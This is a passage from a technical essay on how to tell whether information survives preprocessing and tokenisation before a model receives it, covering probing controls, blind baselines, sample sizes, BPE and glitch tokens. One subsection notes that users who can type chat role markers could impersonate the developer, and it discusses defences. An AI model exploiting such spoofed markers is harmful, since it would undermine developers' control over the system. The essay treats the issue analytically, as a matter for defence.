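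- **A frequency limit.** Sound sampled 16,000 times a second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. If the pipeline filters out everything higher before it resamples, a property that exists only above 8,000 hertz is gone. Without the filter, high frequencies reappear as false lower ones, and a trace of the property may survive in them.
- **A bit count.** Suppose that a patch shows four random letters and that a quantiser replaces the patch with one of 16,384 codes. There are 456,976 possible strings, so no decoder can name the right one more than 3.6% of the time.

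By the data-processing inequality, such a proof also covers everything that the model computes from that input.

### Answers that come from context

A decoder's success is evidence that a property survived only if the decoder could not have got the answer another way. The dispute over DeepSeek-OCR shows how hard this can be to establish. Wei and colleagues tested whether a long text takes up fewer tokens as an image than as text. They had the model transcribe 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each, using 64 or 100 vision tokens per page. The transcription was about 97% correct with up to ten text tokens per vision token and about 60% correct with nearly twenty, although the second figure comes from only four pages.

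The part of DeepSeek-OCR that writes the transcription is a language model with three billion parameters, and a language model can often supply a word that it cannot see. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tried to take that help away. They rendered text from the same collection of pages as clean images, then replaced key words with absurd ones of similar shape, and finally replaced the whole text with random strings of two to ten letters. Average precision fell as follows:

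| Mode | Vision tokens | Natural text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 64 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Small | 100 | 95.2% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| Base | 256 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

Some of the model's errors are plainly guesses, such as "Square" for "Squeaker" and "already" for the misspelling "ayreadl". With 256 tokens, though, absurd words made almost no difference, so the model relied on the sense of the sentence mainly when it had few tokens.

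The drop on random letters does not prove that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from the language model's guesses, although Liang and colleagues treat it as conclusive. Random letters are also harder because they carry more information. A random letter in mixed case carries 5.7 bits, while a letter of ordinary English carries one or two because the rest of the text makes it fairly predictable. The vision tokens must therefore convey several times as much information for a page of random letters. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that locates text before recognising it, lost only five points on the random pages and scored 89.5%, so the rendered pages were legible, but this result shows that the letters survived shrinking to 512 pixels only if PaddleOCR read the pages at that size.

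*Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding* (Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) raises a different objection. Simple methods that compress the text directly reconstruct it at least as well as DeepSeek-OCR's vision encoder, and good reconstruction does not establish that the compressed form is useful to a language model. The second point does not undermine a survival test, which only checks whether the property is still present.

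Milder ways of removing context have the opposite weakness of leaving some of it in place. Zhuang and colleagues cut their source texts into blocks and shuffled the blocks, which removes clues that span blocks but keeps the sentences within each block intact. Liu and colleagues shuffled the characters and measured the gap in scores between normal and shuffled text. For the OCR model PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the gap grew from 3.6 points at full resolution to 31.0 at 448 pixels. Context therefore helped more when the image was poor, which is also when researchers are most likely to run a survival test.

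Liu and colleagues caution that shuffled text is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) faced the same problem with altered Greek and Arabic texts. Errors rose faster for every vision-language model than for any traditional recogniser, which would fit either explanation. The study therefore also compared the probabilities the models gave each token with and without the image, and found that some errors depended heavily on the image. For example, when the models wrote Latin letters in place of Greek ones, they were misreading the page rather than ignoring it.

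The same problem arises with questions about photographs. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were gone, and asked three models the questions at every step. They counted an answer as surviving only if it stayed the same at all seven levels. Independent random guesses on a yes-or-no question would meet this criterion less than 1% of the time. Depending on the model, between 28.7% and 48.1% of answers survived.

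On RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, the strongest blur reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were still 93.3% correct. A model that made full use of every clear picture and answered "no" whenever a picture was too blurred to judge would produce much the same figures, because its "no" answers would survive the blur and be as accurate as they had been on the clear pictures. The accuracy of the unchanged answers therefore does not show that the models made little use of those pictures.

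The experiment shows that a correct answer about a degraded image is poor evidence that the relevant detail survived. Zhou and colleagues also asked the questions without an image. The models got 34.8%, 37.8% and 34.2% right, compared with 37.2%, 34.1% and 34.8% under the strongest blur. Without the text-only figures, someone might have mistaken a score of 37% for evidence that a third of the visual information had survived.

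A survival test needs a blind baseline, which measures how well the decoder can guess the property without seeing it. The researcher masks the region that contains the property, retrains the decoder, and counts only the improvement over the masked version. Printing random digits in otherwise normal pages is a stricter test, because the decoder can't guess them from context. Unlike shuffling the text, it keeps the rest of the page similar to the decoder's training data.

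### Detail that the decoder invents

Decoders that generate text or images create a further problem, because their output looks equally convincing whether or not its details came from the input. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes vision-language models that silently rewrite imperfect text instead of transcribing it. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same risk in transcriptions of badly degraded historical documents, where a model's knowledge of modern language can introduce errors. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, a story mentioned a bookstore on Xingfu Road. DeepSeek-OCR put it on Yingxiu Road when the page held 2,500 tokens and on Kingfisher Road when it held 3,000, and a reader with only the transcription would not have noticed either error.

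A low average error rate doesn't show that a property survived, because one wrong digit on a page of 3,000 characters adds only 0.03 percentage points to the character error rate. The researcher has to score the property itself against a known answer. This also applies to images that a generative decoder rebuilds from codes, however sharp they look. The researcher can use a minimal pair, such as two pages that are identical except that one has a 3 where the other has an 8. If the decoder writes a 3 for both, it supplied the digit itself rather than recovering it from the codes. If the decoder's output is partly random, the researcher can also run it several times on the same codes and see whether the digit changes.

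### Labels that the decoder memorises

A decoder or probe can also score well by memorising the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so every "cat" might be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

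A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, which reduced selectivity to 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

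Selectivity can change which layer appears to encode a property best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise its label.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task always gives it the same tag. The control is therefore a different kind of problem, best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control accuracy is supposed to depend only on the probe, yet it dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. A low control score may thus mean that the probe is weak or that the activations make words hard to identify.

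A control can often be designed to preserve whatever cue the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates varied with the activation's position, so a probe could have done well by detecting only the position. The control shuffled labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls.

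In a survival test, careful splitting of the data is the main way to stop a decoder from succeeding by memorisation. If two scans of one page fall on either side of the split, a decoder can recognise the page by its layout and recall its digit, even when the digit is illegible. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, kept the words in its test set out of the training set so that its probe could not rely on memorised answers. Image data should be split by picture or by source. Zhou and colleagues grouped pictures by a hash, a short code computed from the file's content, to keep duplicates together. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) removed near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, which also matches pictures that are merely similar, and drew a second test set from separate sources. For the footnotes, the researcher should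 split by document.

A control task also helps interpret a probe's failure. If a probe scores at chance on the digit but easily learns random labels attached to each journal's name, then its training works and the activations are readable, so its failure on the digit is more informative.

### Sample size and the footnote

Every accuracy in such a test is an estimate from a limited number of cases. For an accuracy p measured on n independent cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

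p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula is valid only if the cases are independent. Footnotes from the same document share fonts and scanners, so with a thousand footnotes from twenty documents, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Return to the digit in the footnote, this time in 8-point type, on an A4 page that the pipeline shrinks to a height of 1,024 pixels. At 300 dots per inch, the scan is 3,508 pixels high and 8-point type takes up 33 of them. After shrinking, about 10 are left. The type size includes room for the tails of letters such as "g", so the digit itself is about 7 pixels tall. The researcher prints a random digit on each of 21,000 pages, trains on 20,000 and tests on 1,000 from other documents. The accuracies below are invented, and they show two ways the test might turn out:

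| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder on the original scan | 99% | 99% |
| Decoder on the shrunken page | 12% | 92% |
| Decoder on the shrunken page, footnote masked | 10% | 10% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 11% | 11% |

In outcome A, the decoder's interval on the shrunken page runs from 10% to 14%, so the result is barely compatible with chance. With 10,000 test pages, the same 12% would have an interval of 11.4% to 12.6%, and the researcher could say that a faint trace of the digit had survived. With 100 pages, the interval would run from about 6% to 18%, and the researcher couldn't tell whether any trace had survived. All three intervals describe only this decoder. A better one might score far higher, so the upper end of the interval is not an upper limit on the input ceiling.

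Outcome A is also suspect because simple electronic displays show all ten digits on a grid five dots wide and seven high, so a clean digit 7 pixels tall should be readable. The researcher should check whether the crops miss the footnote, whether the labels are off by a page, and whether the pipeline also compresses the image heavily. Repeating the test on pages shrunk to 2,048 and 1,536 pixels would help show where accuracy starts to fall. To check for exact collisions, the researcher can make ten copies of a page that differ only in the digit and compare the model inputs. If the ten inputs are identical on page after page, the pipeline has removed the digit. If they differ, the researcher can report only that a decoder trained on 20,000 pages did not recover it.

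Outcome B is much easier to interpret. The decoder's interval is 90.3% to 93.7%, and its 10% accuracy on the masked version rules out help from the rest of the page. The digit therefore reached the model in a readable form on at least about nine in ten pages. The probe's interval, 9.1% to 12.9%, includes chance, and the pipeline cannot be the reason, so the explanation must lie in the model or the probe. The easiest next step is to move the probe to the image tokens that cover the footnote. The decoder's 92% accuracy applies to pages like the ones in the test, so smaller type, a worse scanner or a lower token limit would require a new measurement.

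## Text: what tokenisation deletes and what it only hides

In most current language models, splitting text into tokens deletes nothing. Text gets lost in other steps, such as clean-up before tokenisation and truncation after it. But splitting does hide the letters, because the model receives a number for each token and has to learn from its training data which letters the number stands for.

### Byte-pair encoding

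Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens. *From Bytes to Subwords* (van der Goot, 2026) surveyed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that every model whose name gave a size in billions of parameters used BPE.

BPE starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. For example, a tiny corpus might contain "the" six times, "then" four times and "hen" three times. Its starting tokens would be t, h, e and n, numbered 1 to 4.

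1. The pair h and e occurs 13 times, more than any other, so "he" becomes token 5.
2. The pair t and "he" now occurs ten times, so "the" becomes token 6.
3. The pair "the" and n occurs four times and the pair "he" and n three times, so "then" becomes token 7.

To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "then" goes from t-h-e-n to t-he-n to the-n, and finally to the single token 7. The word "hen" stops at he-n, which is 5, 4. The word "teen" contains none of the learned pairs, so it stays as 1, 3, 3, 4. The order of the merges matters because, with a corpus full of "ten" and "pen", BPE would have learned to join e and n first, and the e in "then" would have merged with the n instead of the h.

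Joining the tokens again gives back the original word. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, turn this into a formal condition. They treat a tokeniser as two maps, an encoder τ from text to tokens and a decoder κ from tokens to text, and call it exact if

κ(τ(x)) = x for every text x

An exact tokeniser has no collisions. If two different texts had the same tokens, the decoder would have to return both from the same input, which is impossible.

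A tokeniser can fail the test even if its encoder gives every text a different token sequence. The decoder can cause the failure, for example by removing the spaces before punctuation marks.

BPE meets the condition if its starting tokens cover every possible input. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) note in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that covering all characters takes thousands of starting tokens, whereas covering all bytes takes only 256. A tokeniser that starts from bytes can therefore encode any file without loss, as long as no other software changes the text first.

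### Clean-up before the tokeniser

Other software often changes the text before it reaches the tokeniser. Gastaldi and colleagues list lowercasing, stripping accents, removing punctuation and making whitespace uniform as common steps that produce collisions, even when the tokeniser itself is exact. Replacing every run of spaces with a single space is harmless in a novel, but in a Python program it erases the differences in indentation that determine which lines belong to a loop.

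In Modern Greek, an accent can be the only difference between two words. *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2024) gives the example of νόμος, "law", and νομός, "county". GreekBERT, a language model for Greek, was trained on text without accents, so it receives both words as the same tokens. It can still tell them apart when the rest of the sentence is about courts or geography, but no probe on the isolated word can do better than always guessing the more common one. Gorman and Pinter suggest that the missing accents may explain why GreekBERT does poorly at analysing word forms.

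Accent stripping is also uneven. The usual method splits each character into a base letter and its marks, then deletes the marks. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, does not treat the stroke in the Polish ł or the Danish ø as a separate mark, so both letters stay unchanged while é becomes e. A probe for accented letters might seem to work in Danish and fail in French because the French accents were deleted before the text reached the model.

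Unicode normalisation deletes the difference between some text that looks identical on screen but consists of different bytes. The letter é, for example, can be a single character or an e followed by a combining accent, and normalisation converts both to the same form. There are four official forms. The most common is NFC, which joins letters and accents into single characters where it can. Van der Goot found NFC in 242 of the pipelines he examined and the other forms in nine.

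Researchers disagree about whether to normalise text. Gorman and Pinter recommend it, because otherwise a model treats differently encoded copies of the same visible word as unrelated. They retrained a grammatical parser on a collection of Hindi sentences in which some letters occurred in two encodings, and normalising the text raised its score from 87.09 to 87.38. Van der Goot argues that the choice of encoding can itself be informative, since it depends on how people type. To test this, he trained a simple classifier to recognise 2,307 languages from sequences of one to five characters. It was right 91.75% of the time on the original text and 91.70% after NFC normalisation. The difference is tiny, but the classifier did better on the original text in all ten random splits of the data.

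The two results are compatible. Normalisation cannot add information about any property, but it can make a property easier to learn from limited data, as it did for the parser. It removes evidence when the property depends on the encoding. For language, the loss was 0.05 percentage points, because nearly all the evidence is in the letters. Normalisation could remove most of the evidence needed to test whether a model represents which keyboard software a writer used.

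### Unknown symbols and truncated documents

Tokenisers without a complete set of starting tokens need a rule for text they cannot encode. Firestone and colleagues distinguish three options. The tokeniser can stop with an error, drop the offending part or replace it with a special symbol. The last two create collisions, in which different texts produce the same tokens. If the symbol stands for any unknown word, the model receives the same token for all unknown words. After Gorman and Pinter removed the vowel marks from one short Arabic passage, the tokeniser of multilingual BERT, an older model for about a hundred languages, replaced three words in the passage with such a symbol.

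Byte-level tokenisers avoid the problem, but the same kind of replacement can happen earlier, when software converts a file's bytes into characters. Most text today uses the UTF-8 encoding, and many programs replace bytes that are invalid in UTF-8 with a question mark in a black diamond. If a program reads an old German address list as UTF-8 when it was saved in a different encoding, "Müller" and "Möller" both become an M, a black diamond and "ller". The round trip from text to tokens and back still succeeds because the tokeniser preserves the diamond, so the test has to start from the original file to catch the loss.

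Models have a maximum input length, and many pipelines truncate longer texts. Two contracts that differ only in a clause beyond the limit become identical inputs, so a probe for that clause will fail on any model.

The limit is set in tokens, so the amount of text that fits depends on the language and the spelling. In Gorman and Pinter's examples, LLaMA's tokeniser needed 98 tokens for a Hebrew sentence with vowel marks and 42 without them. At that rate, a document with vowel marks reaches the limit after less than half as much text. A study that compares languages should record how much of each document was left after truncation. Otherwise, it may report that a model represents some property less well in Hebrew when the model was only given less Hebrew text.

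### The origin of a passage

Chat systems combine the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens. If the software simply joins the texts, it deletes the information about who wrote what. Suppose a developer writes "Translate this letter. Answer in French." and the user adds "Dear Anna". If the developer instead writes only "Translate this letter." and the user writes "Answer in French. Dear Anna", the joined text is the same, so no probe could detect who asked for French.

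Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a more general result about guessing the origin of a passage from a single vector. Let P be the distribution of vectors that come from trusted text and Q the distribution of those from untrusted text. If both origins are equally likely, the lowest error rate that any decoder can achieve is

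½ × (1 − TV(P, Q))

where TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no vectors in common. The formula is a standard one. Pant and colleagues add that the distance must be below 1 for the vectors at the first layer, because a word such as "write" has the same embedding whoever typed it. Some error is therefore unavoidable.

They compared the token frequencies of published system prompts (the instructions developers give to chatbots) with those of 50,000 user messages and found an overlap of 52% to 55%, depending on the tokeniser. The total variation distance is one minus this overlap, so the best guess at a token's origin from its embedding alone would be wrong 26% to 27% of the time. Even this overstates how well embeddings reveal origin, because the guess relies on differences in topic and style that would disappear if a user wrote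 like a developer.

The proof covers only the embeddings. For deeper layers, where a vector also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume that the two distributions overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the average vectors of the two kinds of text were further apart at layer 8 than at the embeddings, then somewhat closer in the last layers. These distances don't establish that the distributions overlap, and the separation may again reflect the texts' topics.

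Chat systems usually insert role markers, special tokens that show where each speaker's turn begins. With markers, the two versions of the French example become different inputs, and a probe could in principle recover the author. But the markers are only as reliable as the software that inserts them. If users can type a marker and the tokeniser treats it as a real one, they can imitate another speaker exactly. Pant and colleagues point to a design called ASIDE as a firmer solution, because it gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer on, and users cannot change which kind their text gets.

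If a probe for authorship fails when the model is given plain text instead of its normal chat format, the researcher may learn nothing about the model from the failure.

### Letters the model never sees

A token's number determines its spelling, so the input ceiling for any question about the token's letters is 100%. But you can't tell from the numbers 6 and 7 in the toy vocabulary that "the" and "then" share three letters.

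A probe can memorise the spellings of the tokens in its training set, so the researcher has to test it on other tokens. It can succeed on those only if tokens with similar spellings have something in common in their vectors.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?* They trained a small neural network for each letter of the alphabet to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. They kept forms of the same word, such as "walk" and "walked", together in either the training set or the test set. They measured performance with F1, which accounts for both missed letters and false alarms. For the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they reported a score of 93.7, compared with 48.4 for random vectors.

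Part of this success came from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that can detect adverbs will often predict the y correctly without any information about spelling.

The headline figure was also too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, noticed that it matched the results for the letter z alone, and Kaushal and Mahowald had found that rare letters are easier to detect. Over the whole alphabet, Sato and Sasano measured 88.0% accuracy for GPT-J.

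Sato and Sasano then corrected for token length. A long token is more likely than a short one to contain any given letter, and embeddings carry information about length, so a probe can do better than chance by answering "yes" for long tokens. When they matched the tokens with and without each letter for length, GPT-J's accuracy fell to 84.0% and GPT-2's fell from 79.4% to 75.5%, so most of the original effect remained.

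### How a model spells

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) compared what models can spell with what a probe can recover from their embeddings. They tested LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B on single tokens of five or more lower-case letters, including word fragments such as "libert". Given three examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly and Amber spelled 58.9%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time but did worse on later letters.

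The letters were much harder to recover from the embeddings. Linear probes could not extract them at all, so Hiraoka and Inui used small neural networks, one for each position in the word. For the three models with large vocabularies, these networks identified the first letter of unseen tokens more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy dropped steadily from the second letter to the fifth. Amber's embeddings gave poor results even for the first letter. Anyone who probed only the embeddings would have underestimated how much spelling information these models encode, and with linear probes would have found none.

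Hiraoka and Inui looked for where the missing letters come from by having the models spell each word and probing every layer just before each next letter. For the third letter of "token", for example, they read the activation at the "o" in "t o" and tried to predict the "k". In most models, probe accuracy dipped in the early-to-middle layers and then jumped. In LLaMA3-8B the jump came about 45% of the way through the network, and by the last layer the probes were about as accurate as the model's own spelling.

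Besides probing a different layer, this experiment differs from the one on embeddings because the model was already spelling. Its upper layers were preparing to output the next letter, so a probe on those layers partly picks up the upcoming answer. The result shows that the model can retrieve the spelling from its weights when a prompt asks for it, but not that the letters of "token" would be readable in the middle layers while the model summarises a news article. A probe could fail to identify the fourth letter there even though the model spells the word perfectly on request.

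### Where the knowledge of letters comes from

If a model only ever sees numbers, it can learn spelling only from patterns in which tokens appear together. Sato and Sasano looked for those patterns by training small language models on altered text. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary entry with a random string of letters and used the same string every time, so the grammar stayed intact but the spelling no longer had any connection with meaning. In the other, they replaced every letter at random each time, which left only the spaces and the pattern of capitals. They trained one model of each kind with BPE tokens and one with whole words as tokens. These are the accuracies of the letter probes, where guessing gives 50%:

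| Tokens | Normal text | Fixed random strings | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Whole words | 61.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The 58.2% accuracy on random letters is surprising, because there is no language to learn from. It comes from BPE itself. If a tokeniser merges t and h early, it will rarely leave a t at the end of one token and an h at the start of the next. A token that is seldom followed by tokens beginning with h is therefore more likely to end in t, and a model can pick up this pattern by predicting the next token, without any concept of letters. To test this explanation, Sato and Sasano built a tokeniser with their own merge rules, which gave 62.4% on random letters. When they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which destroys the traces of the merges, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

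English spelling provides another clue. Sato and Sasano also cut words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probes scored 50.1% on blocks at the start of a word and 80.3% on blocks inside a word, because the preceding block limits which letters can follow.

On altered text, the whole-word probes scored 50% because nothing in the training text connected a word's letters with how the word was used, so the model could not learn them. The input pipeline does not explain this negative result, since every token still had a fixed spelling and a decoder with the vocabulary list would have scored 100%.

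### Counting characters without seeing them

Patterns in normal text are strong enough to support fairly precise calculations. Many documents, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to know how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers broke ordinary prose into lines at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model had adapted to each width and put the breaks in the right places with high probability.

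The number of characters in the line is easy to find in the model once one looks for it. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted it with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation as follows:

1. The embedding of each token contains its length in characters.
2. Several attention heads, which are components that combine information from different positions, estimate the count in the first layer. They multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads together reach an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.
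3. Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines and work out how much space is left.
4. Near the end of the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it expects next. If the word will not fit, it predicts a line break.

To confirm that the model uses the count, they replaced the part of the activation that carries it with that part's average value for a different position in the line. The model moved its line breaks accordingly. When they deleted that part altogether, predictions got much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere.

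Gurnee and colleagues nearly missed all this. They first tried probing and patching without any other guide and made little progress. They attribute this to probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. The probes worked only after the researchers had used a sparse dictionary of features to identify the separate quantities. If they had stopped earlier, they might have reported that the model does not track line length, and that conclusion would have looked plausible because the model never receives individual characters as input.

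Researchers can make the same mistake with a dictionary of features, particularly when software writes the labels. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* used sparse autoencoders to repeat the experiment on openly available models. It found features that respond most strongly at a particular distance along the line, but their automatic descriptions often missed their role in counting, so a search of the descriptions for "line length" could have found nothing. It also found that larger models were not always better at predicting line breaks, so a negative result for one model is weak evidence about another.

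### Tokens with barely trained vectors

Sometimes the input is intact and the tokeniser is exact, but the model has hardly learned what a token means. In the toy vocabulary, "he" (token 5) appears on its own only in "hen". If the model's training text doesn't contain the word "hen", token 5 never occurs in it. The token stays in the vocabulary because BPE needed it as a step towards "the", but training barely changes its embedding. Real vocabularies also have such tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a step towards "Infrastructure", and the model cannot handle it reliably by itself.

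Glitch tokens are tokens that make a model behave erratically. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes this behaviour to the tokens occurring too rarely in training for their embeddings to settle. Land and Bartolo (2024) introduced a way to find candidates using only the embeddings. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of multilingual tokenisers, applied this method by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data and averaging their embeddings. Real tokens with embeddings close to that average have probably had little training too.

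Other tests measure the model's behaviour. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one of the three tasks for 14.9% of tokens, with rates ranging from 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% for Mistral-7B. This criterion is broad, since a model may know a word well and still miscount its letters. Repetition is a better test of whether the model can identify the token at all, and failure rates on that task were about 7% to 10%.

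Two of Tang and colleagues' results confirm that these failures arise in the model. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 share a tokeniser and so receive the same token numbers, but the smaller version failed on 22,026 tokens and the larger one on 15,878. They also replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text, which repaired 85% of the failures on average without changing the model.

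Barely trained tokens can produce misleading negative results for rare names, technical terms and fragments of computer code. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", an organisation that publishes an icon library. A model described a game about building forts when it received the name as a single token, but gave the right answer when the name contained a space. A probe for whether a text concerns software would probably also fail on the single token, even though the model stores information about the library. Asking the model to repeat each important term before running the probe is a quick way to catch such cases.

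## Changing the tokenisation to test a negative result

One way to check a negative result on text is to split the text differently and run the probe again. An exact tokeniser loses no information, so the input ceiling is the same however the text is split. If a probe fails on one split and succeeds on another, the failure must come from how the model handles the tokens or how the probe reads them, not from information missing from the input.

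The version of this test that needs the least compute keeps the model's weights fixed and splits the same text into different tokens. Training several models that differ only in their tokeniser takes far more compute. Models that read bytes usually take the most to compare, because their inputs are several times as long.

### Separating the letters of a word

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, used the less demanding version to study what text-only models represent about sound. Their rhyme probe is a linear classifier that takes the activation at the last token of a pair of words and predicts whether the words rhyme. They collected 200 rhyming and 200 non-rhyming pairs. To stop the probe from just comparing endings, they excluded rhyming pairs that shared their last three letters, so "night" and "kite" could qualify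 but "procrastination" and "verification" could not. They trained on 80% of the pairs, tested on the rest and averaged the results of ten random splits. As a control, they trained the same probe on random vectors, and it scored between 48.7% and 51.7%.

They then put a slash between the letters, so that "boy" reached the model as b, /, o, /, y. These are the probe's accuracies without and with slashes:

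| Model | Embedding layer | 20% of the way up | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.0% → 68.6% | 67.6% → 74.5% | 70.5% → 78.1% |
| GPT-2 | 63.4% → 71.7% | 64.7% → 76.9% | 61.6% → 77.5% |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 68.2% → 73.2% | 68.6% → 82.5% | 67.0% → 82.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5% → 55.8% | 80.6% → 81.1% | 74.7% → 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.4% → 56.3% | 80.7% → 85.4% | 78.4% → 76.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5% → 56.3% | 79.8% → 85.1% | 74.9% → 79.5% |

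The gains are large for GPT-2 and GPT-neo. Someone who had probed only GPT-2's last layer on normal text would have reported a weak trace of rhyme, but the same weights gave a much stronger one with slashes. The gains are smaller in the larger models, and the slashes lowered the score in the last layer of Llama 3. All ten runs use the same 400 pairs, so a difference of a point or two might not hold for other words.

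Besides changing the size of the pieces, slashes lengthen the input, which gives the model more positions at which to compute, and they make the text look like a spelling exercise. Liao and Shi found similar gains with commas and dots, so the particular symbol does not matter. But commas and dots also lengthen the input, so this check does not rule out the other explanations.

At the embedding layer, the activation at the last token contains no information about the first word of the pair, but a probe on it still separated rhyming from non-rhyming pairs with 72.5% accuracy in Llama 3.1. Rhyme is a relation between two words, so the probe must have used some other difference between the two sets of pairs.

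One such difference is probably length. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-neo add a code for each token's position to its embedding. Once slashes separate the letters, the position of the last token shows how many letters the pair has. BERT's input normally ends with the same marker, so only position can vary in its last embedding. Its score was exactly 68.6% whether the letters were separated by slashes, commas or dots. Mistral and the Llama models do not add position at this layer. With slashes, their last embedding represents a single letter, and their scores fell to about 56%.

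Much of GPT-2's 77.5% score in the last layer may therefore be due to length. The random vectors could not reveal this because they contain no information about the words. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would detect only memorisation. To isolate rhyme, the researcher would have to match the rhyming and non-rhyming pairs for length and check that the probe scores at chance on the embeddings.

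The slashes also did not reliably improve the models' own answers when Liao and Shi asked them whether two words rhyme. Either the models did not use the extra information about sound, or the extra information was mostly about length.

### Tokens and syllables

Liao and Shi also measured how badly a tokeniser's splits match a word's syllables. A word of n + 1 letters has n gaps between letters. Their syllabification–tokenization alignment distance (STAD) is

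STAD = (gaps where only one of the two splits has a boundary) / n

For example, "musical" has six gaps between letters. Its syllables are mu-si-cal, with boundaries in the second and fourth gaps. If a tokeniser splits the word as mus-ical, the only boundary is in the third gap. The two splits differ in three of the six gaps, so the distance is 0.5.

For each model, they took 1,000 words with a distance of zero and 1,000 with a distance above 0.25, then trained linear probes to predict the number of syllables. In Llama 3.1, a fifth of the way up, R² was 0.936 for the aligned words and 0.783 for the misaligned ones. (Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0.)

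This comparison favours the aligned words for a reason unrelated to sound. At a distance of zero, every token is one syllable, so a probe can count syllables by counting tokens. BERT's embedding layer, where the number of tokens can be read from the position code, reached an R² of 0.999 on aligned words and 0.404 on the others.

A probe for pronunciation is less open to this shortcut, and it showed a smaller gap between aligned and misaligned words. At its best layer, Llama 3.1 scored 0.387 on aligned words and 0.349 on misaligned ones. Both scores are low, but Liao and Shi numbered the 39 speech sounds of English and used a linear regression to predict the numbers. A model's activations need not follow that arbitrary order, so a low score may reflect the numbering more than the model.

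The two groups of words also differ in other ways. Misaligned words had more relatives in other languages, such as "muzikal" for "musical". Liao and Shi suggest that the variety of spellings leads tokenisers to split these words in odd places. They describe most of their analysis as correlational.

Their last experiment is better evidence that the tokeniser does not set a hard limit on what the model can learn about sound. They added only two marker tokens to Llama 3.1's tokeniser and trained the model on examples that spell out pronunciations. It improved at judging rhymes, counting syllables and transcribing words, while its scores on two general benchmarks fell by about one point each.

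### Why models tolerate unusual splits

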